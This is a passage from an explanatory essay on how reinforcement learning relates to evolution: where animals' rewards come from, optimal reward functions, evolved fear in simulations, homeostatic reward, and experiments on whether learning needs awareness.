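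These conditions matter because, with larger steps, a rat that happens to turn right several times may become so likely to turn right that it hardly ever tries left again. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that this kind of learner stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. It can therefore lose a good action by chance, much as a small population can lose a good variant. Börgers and Sarin also found that, when their conditions fail, a second effect can appear, called probability matching, which is a tendency to choose each option about as often as it is rewarded instead of always choosing the better one.

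This learner is much simpler than the temporal-difference learner. It doesn't estimate values and cannot connect a reward with an action several steps earlier. Researchers later extended the result to some learners that estimate the value of each action. According to Garrido-Merchán, the limit then contains an extra term for exploration, which, like mutation, keeps rare actions from disappearing. But *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that this work mostly covers situations in which an action earns a payoff without changing what the learner faces next. That mostly leaves out cases such as a rat in a maze, where each turn changes the rat's situation.

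### Learning as selection within a lifetime

Long before these proofs, psychologists had noticed that the law of effect resembles natural selection, since it preserves successful actions much as selection preserves successful variants. In *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981), B. F. Skinner argued that both are examples of one kind of causation, found only in living things and the machines they make. He added the evolution of cultures as a third example. Behaviour shaped by natural selection works well only in conditions like those of the past. Learning, on his account, lets an individual acquire behaviour suited to new conditions.

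According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1975 that whenever anything becomes better adapted, the improvement must ultimately come from a process of generating options and testing them. Dennett later arranged living things in a tower with four levels. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only over generations. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error, while "Popperian" creatures can test an action in their heads first. "Gregorian" creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have worked out.

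Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett's tower leaves out classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs did not have to try anything out to learn that a bell meant food. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn in this way, though the survey he relies on did not report trial-and-error learning in any worm. He admits that the two kinds of learning are hard to separate in practice, because an animal that acts and gets food may also learn that the sensation of acting predicts food. Even so, Dennett's claim looks too strong if it is meant to cover all learning.

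Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, tried to turn the analogy into a theory. They started from the Price equation, which divides the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and fitness, meaning how far the two vary together. The other covers changes between parents and their offspring. Borgstede and Eggert applied the equation again within a single individual, treating an animal that survives as its own offspring. They arrived at a "covariance-based law of effect":

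w · Δb = β · Cov(p, b) + δ

Here b is the share of time the animal spends on some behaviour, Δb is the change in the average of b, and w is the animal's fitness. The variable p is something that predicts fitness, such as food, and β measures how strongly p predicts fitness across the population. All other changes are included in δ. Suppose a bird spends 20%, 40% and 60% of three mornings at one patch, and finds 4, 5 and 6 grams of food. Food increases with time at the patch, so the law predicts that the bird will spend more time there. If the bird had found 5 grams every morning, the covariance would be zero, and under the law any change would have to come from δ.

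Borgstede and Eggert show that their framework fits blocking and other findings. But *The Value of Price* argues that the Price equation by itself only describes evolutionary processes and doesn't explain them. The same worry applies to the new law, which relates averages over long periods but doesn't show how a bird's brain registers food or changes the bird's habits. Another critic, whom Borgstede discusses in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, thinks the analogy is unnecessary because natural selection shaped the learning mechanisms, which already connects learning with evolution.

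### Where the analogy fails

"Selection" is a loose word for what happens when a rat learns to press a lever, because the press doesn't make copies of itself as organisms do in natural selection. The rat just becomes more likely to press again.

Real selection can happen within a lifetime, though. The immune system makes many different cells by partly random changes to their DNA, and those that recognise an invader multiply. Some researchers think that patterns of brain activity also copy themselves from one network to another, with the better ones spreading. These proposals remain hypotheses, but Hamidi and Deacon (2025) review them sympathetically in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Learners can also copy each other. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026), individuals adopt each other's policies, and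 this copying produces a term that corresponds directly to selection in the replicator equation.

Variation also arises differently in evolution and in learning. To a good approximation, a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, but an animal is often more likely to try an action that would be. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for a food that had become bad, even though they had never pressed it and received the food in that state. Dennett would answer that the rats were still generating and testing actions, but in their heads. That may be right, but the result doesn't require it, since a rat could work out the value of pressing from what it knows without generating any alternatives at random.

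Natural selection also involves no prediction. Average fitness resembles an expectation, since a variant spreads only if it does better than average. But that is because the variants' shares of the population must add up to 100%, and no part of the population has to estimate the average. A temporal-difference learner can learn from a change in the reward it predicts before any reward arrives, whereas selection can act only on differences in survival and reproduction that have already occurred.

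The replicator equation can describe a population in which no individual ever changes. If 30% of insects always flee and the rest never do, the share that flee can rise even though each insect keeps the same tendency from birth to death. In a learning animal, 30% would instead be that animal's own probability of fleeing. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes the inference to the population as a whole. Natural selection can be called learning in that sense, but not if learning has to be a change in an individual, even where the equations are the same.

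### When an organism has a goal

A bird that feeds its chicks behaves roughly as if it were trying to leave many descendants, because its ancestors were the birds whose behaviour had that result. Biologists often say that the bird feeds its chicks in order to pass on its genes, but this is shorthand, since no bird knows about genes.

Borgstede likewise assumes that animals behave as if they were maximising reward, at least in the kind of environment to which selection has adapted them. He leaves open whether their brains do any such calculation. A much simpler rule may be enough to produce the behaviour, which is also why such descriptions can fail in unusual conditions. For example, bumblebees forage as if they wanted protein, but not when the pollen contains added cellulose.

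In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal when its evolved traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they all contribute to a single overall end. A bee's eyes, wings and fear of hornets largely fit together in this way. This unity can break down when parts of an animal work against each other, as when some genes get into more than half of its sperm while reducing its fertility. Okasha is more critical of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best design.

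Unity of purpose makes it useful to talk about an organism as if it had goals, but it does not show that the organism represents any goal. Passing the devaluation test is evidence that an animal does represent one, so a rat that passes has a goal in a fairly literal sense. Survival and offspring may still be its goals only in the "as if" sense, because the rat can want food without wanting to live longer or knowing that food keeps it alive.

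### Can evolution supply the missing theory of agents?

Reinforcement learning assumes an agent with something to gain. Hamidi and Deacon take up a criticism by David Abel and colleagues, who identified three "dogmas" in the field. Researchers model the environment in detail but have no comparable theory of the agent. They treat learning as a search that ends once a solution is found, and they assume that all goals amount to maximising a single reward.

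Hamidi and Deacon think evolution helps with the last two. Species find new ways of living, so evolution produces organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers rather than converging on one best organism. They suggest that learning also includes an open-ended search for novelty.

They also argue that some biological goals are limits, which no single reward can represent. Suppose a bee wants as much sugar as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 1%. The best feeder carries a 2% risk, and a poorer feeder is safe. The bee should visit the best feeder on half of its days and the poorer one on the other half. A learner that maximises one expected reward never needs to mix like this, because if the dangerous feeder is worth visiting at all, visiting it every day is at least as good. The mathematics is sound, but it's unclear whether animals have such strict limits.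 The honey bees that accepted a small hornet for fairly sweet food seemed to be trading danger against sugar, and a single reward can represent that trade-off.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution alone can't supply the missing theory of the agent. We may explain an animal's rewards by the needs of its body, and those needs by evolution. But evolution requires things that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't explain how such things first arose.

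They therefore look for the beginnings of agency in chemistry. In their model, one process produces molecules that speed up each other's production, and another assembles molecules into a container. Either process alone would use up what it needs and stop. When the two are combined, the container keeps the reacting molecules close to each other, and the reactions supply material to rebuild the container. On their view, the resulting unit can succeed or fail at persisting, unlike a candle flame, which only burns through the fuel that sustains it.

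Hamidi and Deacon admit that this is far from a theory of agency in animals with nervous systems. Their argument also proves less than their slogan "Evolution Does Not Explain Agency" suggests. An explanation can be good even if its preconditions also need explaining. Evolution may not explain why self-maintaining things exist, but it can explain why one of them seeks sugar and another seeks blood.

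## Where do an animal's rewards come from?

To explain why one animal seeks sugar and another seeks blood, we need to know what each animal's brain treats as rewarding. The learning rules described so far work with any reward signal. A temporal-difference learner would seek injury as readily as juice if injury raised its reward signal. In animals, natural selection shapes which events are rewarding over generations, and each animal learns during its lifetime how to bring those events about. A bee inherits a nervous system that responds to sugar, but it has to learn which flowers have nectar this week. Psychologists call a reward primary if it is rewarding without any learning. In the earlier example, juice was a primary reward, and the tone became a secondary reward because it predicted the juice.

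Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward signal always arises inside the animal, although the word "reward" suggests something outside it. A drop of nectar produces no reward until a nervous system responds to it, and the response may depend on how hungry the animal is. Selection can therefore attach reward to anything the nervous system detects, including the animal's own recent behaviour.

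### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all candidates r

- r is a candidate reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each state.
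- h is the history of one whole life, in which the learner uses r to learn in an environment drawn at random from the range.
- F(h) is the fitness achieved in that life.
- E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many such lives.
- "argmax" picks out the candidate with the highest average, and r* is the name for that candidate.

To test a candidate, one puts the learner in a random environment, lets it live and learn, records its fitness at the end, and repeats this many times. The learner never has access to F and only tries to increase r.

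An obvious candidate for the reward function is fitness itself, so that an animal is rewarded whenever something adds to its fitness. The optimal reward function can't do worse than this, because fitness is one of the candidates. Singh and colleagues used simulations to test whether another candidate does better.

### A learner that has to drink before it can eat

In their hungry-thirsty task, the learner lived on a six-by-six grid with barriers. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from life to life. Each meal satisfied the learner's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

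The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number from −1 to 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Every life lasted 75,000 steps. This was the best reward function they found:

| State of the learner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry almost all the time, and while hungry it received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty. Many reward functions led to more eating than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The learner ate most when this penalty was 0.04. With some of the other reward functions, it spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

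A penalty for thirst helps because it makes credit assignment easier. If only eating brings reward, the learner has to discover that drinking made a meal possible many steps later, on the other side of the grid. With the penalty, drinking raises the reward immediately. The reward function could include the need for water because it was the same in every life, but the positions of the food and water varied, so each learner had to find its own route.

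### Rewards for play and exploration

In another task, the learner got its food from two boxes. It had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). The learner therefore kept opening empty boxes, which looked like play. When food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. A learner with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning this when the food appeared.

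Singh and colleagues later found a much larger difference in a foraging task. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only from the same square. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird lived for 10,000 steps.

| What the bird did | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Learned from a reward for eating only | 1.1 |
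| Moved at random | 60.5 |
| Learned from the best reward function | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave the bird some reward for eating and much more for doing something it had not done recently in the same place. When it was rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck. It planned its movements using a model of the world that could not represent which corridors the bird had just searched, so the bird expected worms where it had found them before.

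The result depends on this weakness, since a bird that remembered where it had looked might have done well with a reward only for eating. Singh and colleagues accept that the learner's limits matter more generally. In the boxes task, a reward based on fitness would eventually have been good enough if the learner had lived long enough in an unchanging world. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best by simply trying to have as many descendants as possible, but that any other agent can do better by valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

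These experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not that selection would produce them. The researchers defined fitness as the amount of food eaten and had a computer search through the candidate rewards.

### Learning can make evolution easier

Whether selection finds a good design depends partly on whether animals can learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with an extreme case. Their simulated organisms had 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a small neural network. A gene either fixed its connection as present or absent, or left it for the organism to set by learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible networks was any use. Without learning, selection could not approach it gradually, because an organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none.

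The organisms learned by trying switch settings at random until they hit on the good network. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, so it has about a 62% chance of success in 1,000 attempts. One with 15 correct genes and five switches needs only 32 attempts on average. Organisms with more correct genes therefore tend to succeed earlier in life and leave more offspring, and the correct genes spread even though no organism passes on what it has learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

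Hinton and Nowlan's population found the good network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, but never found it without learning. Selection hardly favoured fixing the last few connections genetically, because the organisms could learn them in a few attempts.

The simulation also assumes something like a reward signal. An organism had to recognise the good network when it found it, or it would have kept changing the switches. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before learning can guide evolution. They suggest that some traits that genes now specify were once goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

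Real learning is rarely a blind search for what selection favours. *Learning and Evolution*, by Nolfi and Floreano, describes an experiment in which simulated creatures reproduced according to how much food they found, but learned during their lives only to predict what their sensors would register next. They still came to eat more than creatures that evolved without learning, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25.

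Inman Harvey objected that the learning might only be repairing damage from mutations. Nolfi tested this by taking creatures that had evolved without learning and letting them learn to predict. They became worse at finding food. So among the creatures that evolved with learning, selection had apparently favoured networks in which learning to predict also improved feeding. Similarly, what an animal's rewards teach it to do well need not be what selection favours, as long as getting better at one tends to improve the other.

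### Inherited evaluations

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world in which selection could shape the learner's goals directly. Each creature had two neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the current situation was, and an action network chose what to do. A creature inherited both, but only the action network changed during its life. A rise in the evaluation from one step to the next made the creature more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a fall made it less likely to. Creatures with a poor evaluation network learned bad habits and tended to die.

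The evaluation that Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited is closer to a value than to a primary reward, because the creatures learned from changes in it. Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted much longer than the others, but they gave no statistical tests and did not report many of their settings.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world with its plants, carnivores, walls and sheltering trees. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

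| Type of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random network | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution and learning together again did best, but only 6% better than learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. This is weak evidence that the creatures evolved good goals. The trials may have been too short for selection to work.

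### When simulated prey evolved fear

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) ran selection for much longer and made the inherited rewards easier to interpret. Like the simulation of parental feeding described earlier, theirs had no fitness score. Prey gained energy from food, and predators from eating prey. Both used energy to move and stay alive. Animals with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

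Offspring inherited four reward weights from their parent, with small random changes. These weights set the rewards for eating, moving, being near prey and being near a predator. Offspring inherited no behaviour, so each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn how to move from the rewards it received. The reward for being near a predator was its weight multiplied by 0.1 and by the reading of the animal's sensor for the nearest predator, which ranged from 0 to 1. For example, a prey animal with a weight of −20 for predators would receive −1 at every step while the sensor read 0.5.

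Kanagawa and Doya call a negative weight for predators "fear". They ran the standard version five times, each time for about 500 generations of prey. Both species evolved a positive weight for eating. Fear became the norm among prey in three runs, but in the other two most prey evolved a positive weight for being near predators. The prey in those two runs also evolved a strong positive weight for being near other prey, so staying in a group may have protected them instead.

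One run contained both strategies. About halfway through, the prey split into two lineages. Animals in one formed larger groups, while those in the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. This fearful lineage eventually became the larger one.

Kanagawa and Doya argue that an innate fear of predators is necessary because no individual can learn from its own death. This explains why such a fear is useful, but their own results suggest it isn't always necessary.

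They then changed the conditions:

- When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, prey evolved more fear and more attraction to each other.
- When food was scarcer, prey became more solitary but not clearly more fearful. The researchers suggest that this was because there were fewer predators. That explanation is not very satisfying, because when food was plentiful there were more predators and yet fewer prey were fearful. The comparison is also shaky, since they could use only 5 of 13 runs with plentiful food, mostly because of extinctions.
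- When the researchers replaced the predators with fixed pits that cost an animal 10 units of energy, fear did not evolve. In all five runs that they analysed, the animals evolved a positive weight for being near pits.

Food had collected around the pits, and an animal with plenty of energy could survive a fall. Being drawn to pits therefore helped the animals find food, although many died there. Their rewards reflected what had helped their ancestors on average, even if it was dangerous.

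Predators with large mouths even evolved a negative weight for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from wiping out their prey. In one run where the weight became high, the number of prey collapsed and the predators died out soon after.

### Learning without reward

Selection can also shape how an animal learns, and this can make reward less important. Rats that become ill after drinking flavoured water learn to avoid the flavour, even if the illness comes much later. If they also saw lights and heard sounds while drinking, they still associate the illness with the flavour rather than with the lights or sounds. A general rule for learning from reward would not favour flavours in this way. The bias makes sense because food and drink are much more likely than lights to make a rat ill.

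Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, simulated how such specialised learning might evolve. Each learner had ten steps to reach a target, and got a reward at the end based on how close it came. The program rotated each learner's view of the target's position by an angle it didn't know, so it had to learn which way to move. A population of 100 evolved for 1,500 generations. Mutations could add a second way of learning, which changed the connections in the learner's network in response to what the learner saw and did, but had no access to the reward.

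At first, the learners relied on reward. From about the tenth generation, the other way of learning began to replace it, and by the end the best learners did not use reward. They moved, saw how the target's apparent position changed, and adjusted. They learned the task in about ten trials, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000. But when the researchers disabled reward learning from the start, evolution made no progress in 1,500 generations.

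This suggests that learning from reward can help selection find better ways of learning, which then replace it. The reward still determined which learners reproduced, although the learners no longer used it. But the researchers gave evolution considerable help by making many of the mutations adjust the offspring's network to reproduce what its parent had learned, rather than change it at random. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically implausible.

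### Reward as a return towards balance

Many of an animal's rewards depend on its body. In the mid-20th century, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily needs create drives such as hunger and thirst, and that reducing a drive is what rewards behaviour. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned a similar idea into a theory of reinforcement learning based on homeostasis, the process that keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range compatible with life.

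In their theory, each variable has a set point, and the animal's drive depends on its distance from the set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the animal regulates only one variable, with a set point of 100. If a meal raises it from 60 to 80, its distance from the set point falls from 40 to 20 and the reward is +20. If the same meal raises it from 95 to 115, the distance grows from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10. The theory therefore explains why the same food can be rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. The animal then learns from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

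Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the body close to its set points. Discounting future rewards is important to this result. With a set point of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, an animal at 60 gets a total reward of 40 by going straight to 100, but only 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 by taking two equal steps. An animal already at 100 can't gain by starving itself down to 60 and then eating its way back, because its total reward would be −40 + 0.9 × 40 = −4.

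*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) lists behaviours that researchers have modelled with this theory, including risk aversion, alcohol tolerance, cocaine addiction and acting before a need arises.

The theory does not cover every reward, though. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject Hull's claim that all motivation comes from bodily needs. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to food or comfort. The optimal-reward framework can include these cases as well as the important one of keeping the body in balance, because it allows anything that tends to increase fitness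 to become rewarding through selection.

### Proxies for fitness

An animal can sense sweetness, warmth or a predator, but not its own fitness, which depends on offspring that do not exist yet. Selection therefore favours rewards for things that correlated with fitness in the past. Singh and colleagues note that even sex, like play, only predicts evolutionary success, though sex predicts it more directly.

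An animal would also have difficulty learning from bodily variables such as blood sugar. Digestion takes time, so the rise in blood sugar is hard to connect with the food that caused it. A sweet taste gives an immediate clue that energy is on its way. Sweetness is therefore a proxy for energy, which is itself a proxy for fitness.

A proxy misleads an animal when it no longer predicts what it used to. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but provides little or no energy. The bumblebees that collected pollen mixed with cellulose were responding to some property that normally indicates good pollen. Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without it sensing anything in the outside world, and animals will work hard for it even when they lack nothing.

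Learning can correct some of these errors. Adams and Dickinson's rats worked less hard for a food after it had become associated with illness. They could learn this only because they had also inherited a negative response to illness. If a food shortened a rat's life by a few months without making it feel ill or producing any other signal it could learn from, the rat could not learn to avoid that food from its own experience.

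The rewards themselves could also change. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) tested a method for updating simulated creatures' rewards according to what they learned and expected. When its survival was threatened, the population gave up a behaviour that had originally brought reward. If rewards are fixed at birth, such a correction can happen only through selection.

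None of these models requires an animal to feel its rewards. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made play and exploration pleasant, but their simulated learners responded only to numbers. The claims that felt pleasure is the proxy, or that feeling arises from regulating a body, go beyond these models.

Even the sign of a reward can change without affecting what the learner does. Suppose we add 1 to every reward in the hungry-thirsty task, so that being hungry and thirsty now earns 0.95 instead of −0.05. The learner used a discount factor of 0.99, so an extra reward of 1 at every step adds 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 to the value of every state. If we also add 100 to each of the learner's initial estimates, it will make exactly the same choices, given the same random events. Its rewards will now all be positive, though most were negative before. We therefore cannot infer from the sign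 of a reward in such a model whether an animal that learned this way would feel pleasure, pain or anything at all.

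## Can an organism learn from reward without feeling anything?

A reinforcement learner in a computer simulation presumably feels nothing, but animals might be able to learn only from rewards they feel, or only about things they consciously perceive. People can report what they are aware of, so psychologists have tested whether they still learn when the signals for reward are hidden from them. Other evidence comes from damaged nervous systems, and from organisms with a very simple nervous system or none.

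### Learning from symbols that nobody sees

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported that people can learn which symbols lead to money without seeing them. Instrumental conditioning means learning from the results of one's actions, as Thorndike's cats did. On each trial, a symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images that masked it. The participant then chose between a safe response, which changed nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third. The experiment had three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each session, and the researchers told participants to follow their intuition.

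To check that the masks worked, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they differed. The 20 participants were right 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet by the end of the money task they chose correctly 63% of the time, and they won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they recognised none of them but liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed the values and prediction errors of a simple reinforcement learner fitted to the participants' choices.

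The learning was weak enough that a few glimpses of the symbols might explain it. It levelled off about halfway through, whereas the researchers thought people would have learned visible symbols in a trial or two. The researchers had also scanned two people whom they excluded because they could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts. The final awareness test came after the learning, and a participant could get 70 of its 120 trials right (58%) without doing significantly better than chance. Participants who did better on this test did not win significantly more money, which is some evidence against the glimpses explanation, but with 20 people only a fairly strong relationship would have been significant.

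Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people learned from masked symbols, but only when attending to where the symbols appeared. Briefly drawing their attention elsewhere prevented the learning.

### Stricter tests

Most later experiments have found no instrumental learning without awareness. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) first used a more sensitive version of the masking task. In a second experiment they hid the pictures by continuous flash suppression, in which flashing patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing a picture shown to the other. They also replaced money with a primary reward and delivered it sooner. Participants did not learn in either experiment.

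The same group planned a close replication of the 2008 study in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020), using the original design and additional statistics. This attempt also failed, according to FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications.

The most informative of these experiments is in Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. The researchers tested 38 people and found, for each person, a symbol display time at which they reported only guessing. After every trial, participants said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. The researchers counted a trial as aware and removed it if the answer was correct and the participant had any confidence in it. They removed 17% of trials and also excluded 12 people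 who had been aware too often.

They measured learning with d′ ("d prime"), which shows how well someone tells two things apart, corrected for any tendency to favour one response. A value of 0 means the person cannot tell them apart. The percentages below are what each d′ would mean for someone with no such tendency.

| Condition | d′ | Equivalent percentage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with visible symbols | 2.90 | 93% |
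| Learning with masked symbols | 0.03 | 51% |
| Effect estimated from the 2008 study | 0.7 | 64% |

The masked result is evidence against even a much weaker effect than the one reported in 2008, although no experiment of this size could rule out a very small one.

Participants then saw masked versions of the symbols they had learned in plain view. They knew which ones to approach, yet their choices fell to chance. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found the same with habits. They gave people 400 training trials of taking or passing up ice creams, then changed which ice creams earned points. When the stimuli were visible, the 75 participants in the analysis made more mistakes where the right response went against their habit. When the stimuli were masked, they chose at chance and did not lean towards the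 habitual response. This is surprising because psychologists commonly assume that habits run without awareness.

These two results also make the failure to learn harder to interpret. If people cannot use masked symbols they already know well, the masks may let through too little information to guide a choice. The experiments would then be weak evidence about whether learning itself needs awareness. Skora and colleagues reply that, in other experiments with similar masks, people did learn which picture went with which sound. Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, that masked cues previously paired with a reward made people favour rewards of a similar kind, but only visible cues made them favour the particular reward the cue had signalled.

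People's hearts normally slow down more after a mistake than after a correct choice. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for this sign of learning by recording heartbeats during the masking task. When participants had noticed the symbol, the interval between heartbeats just after the result was about 23 milliseconds longer for losses than for wins. When they had not noticed it, the difference was about 1 millisecond, although they saw the result just as clearly. However, the experiment did not show that participants learned even from the symbols they noticed, so it is uncertain what their hearts were responding to.

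Hiding the rule instead of the symbol might be a fairer test, since the person can then clearly see everything shown. In a gambling task by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, people's skin showed signs of stress before they chose from risky decks, apparently before they could explain the risk. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully, those who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

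The evidence now favours the view that people learn little or nothing about what to do from cues they cannot see. But these experiments tested only awareness of the cue. Everyone in them was awake, saw the money or tokens and may have been pleased to win them. Even a clear success would have shown only that a conscious person can learn about one thing they don't experience, and the failures don't show that learning depends on pleasure. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) lists instrumental conditioning among the kinds of learning that feeling made possible, but experiments that hide only the cue cannot establish this. A masked symbol is also unavailable for reasoning and deliberate choice, so the failures could come from a lack of access rather than a lack of experience. Block raised the same difficulty about blindsight.

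### A gap between signal and outcome

Another dispute concerns a simpler kind of learning, in which a person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye. After some repetitions, the person blinks at the tone. In delay conditioning, the puff starts before the tone ends. In trace conditioning, the puff starts after the tone ends, often about a second later, so some trace of the tone has to last until then.

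In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that people learned to blink in trace conditioning only if they had noticed the connection between tone and puff. Delay conditioning did not require this. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* recounts that they also found that amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for remembering events, learned normally in delay conditioning but failed in trace conditioning. In the follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, they gave some participants a distracting task, then used a true/false questionnaire to measure what participants had noticed. Keeping people from noticing the connection disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning.

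If trace conditioning required awareness, it would be a convenient test of awareness in animals, which can't describe their experience. According to *Fishnition*, several researchers have argued that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious because they can learn to associate stimuli separated by a gap in time.

But other laboratories have not found the same contrast. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure. Only participants who had noticed the connection between signal and puff learned to respond differently to the two signals, whether or not there was a gap. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* reports a strong relationship between awareness and blinking among 166 people, both with and without a gap. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, the researchers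 hid the connection by mixing two reaction-time tasks. Many participants paid attention to the signal over many trials without noticing that it predicted the puff, and they did not learn to blink. When the researchers told people about the connection, awareness and blinking both increased sharply.

Awareness might produce blinking without being necessary for the underlying learning. Someone who expects a puff of air may blink on purpose, and *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* points out that people can voluntarily produce blinks that look just like conditioned ones. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* notes that amnesic patients who are unaware of the connection between the signal and the puff learn as well as other people, but that people who understand the connection do better than those who don't.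 Deliberate blinking could explain why aware people blink more, but not why unaware people in the newer experiments failed to learn at all.

Other evidence suggests that trace conditioning can occur without awareness. *Fishnition* cites successful trace conditioning with a masked signal and in patients in a vegetative state, who show no outward sign of awareness. Holding information across a gap may not require awareness either. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a multi-site study, found that people can hold information in working memory without having consciously perceived it, though they do better the more clearly they perceive it.

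Researchers disagree partly because of how they measure awareness. People may have forgotten what they noticed by the time they fill in a questionnaire. Sorting them into groups afterwards can also mislead, because a person who caught the occasional glimpse may score at chance through bad luck and end up in the "unaware" group. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, describe this as an effect of regression to the mean, which happens because extreme scores tend to be partly luck. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* re-examines an earlier experiment on learned fear and finds that 6 of its 10 supposedly unaware participants had some knowledge of the connection. The paper's own finding is that people had to know which signal was dangerous to sweat more at a signal for a shock, but their startle reflex could change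 without this knowledge. Whether learning appears to need awareness can therefore depend on which response is measured, even in the same person.

### Vision without the visual cortex

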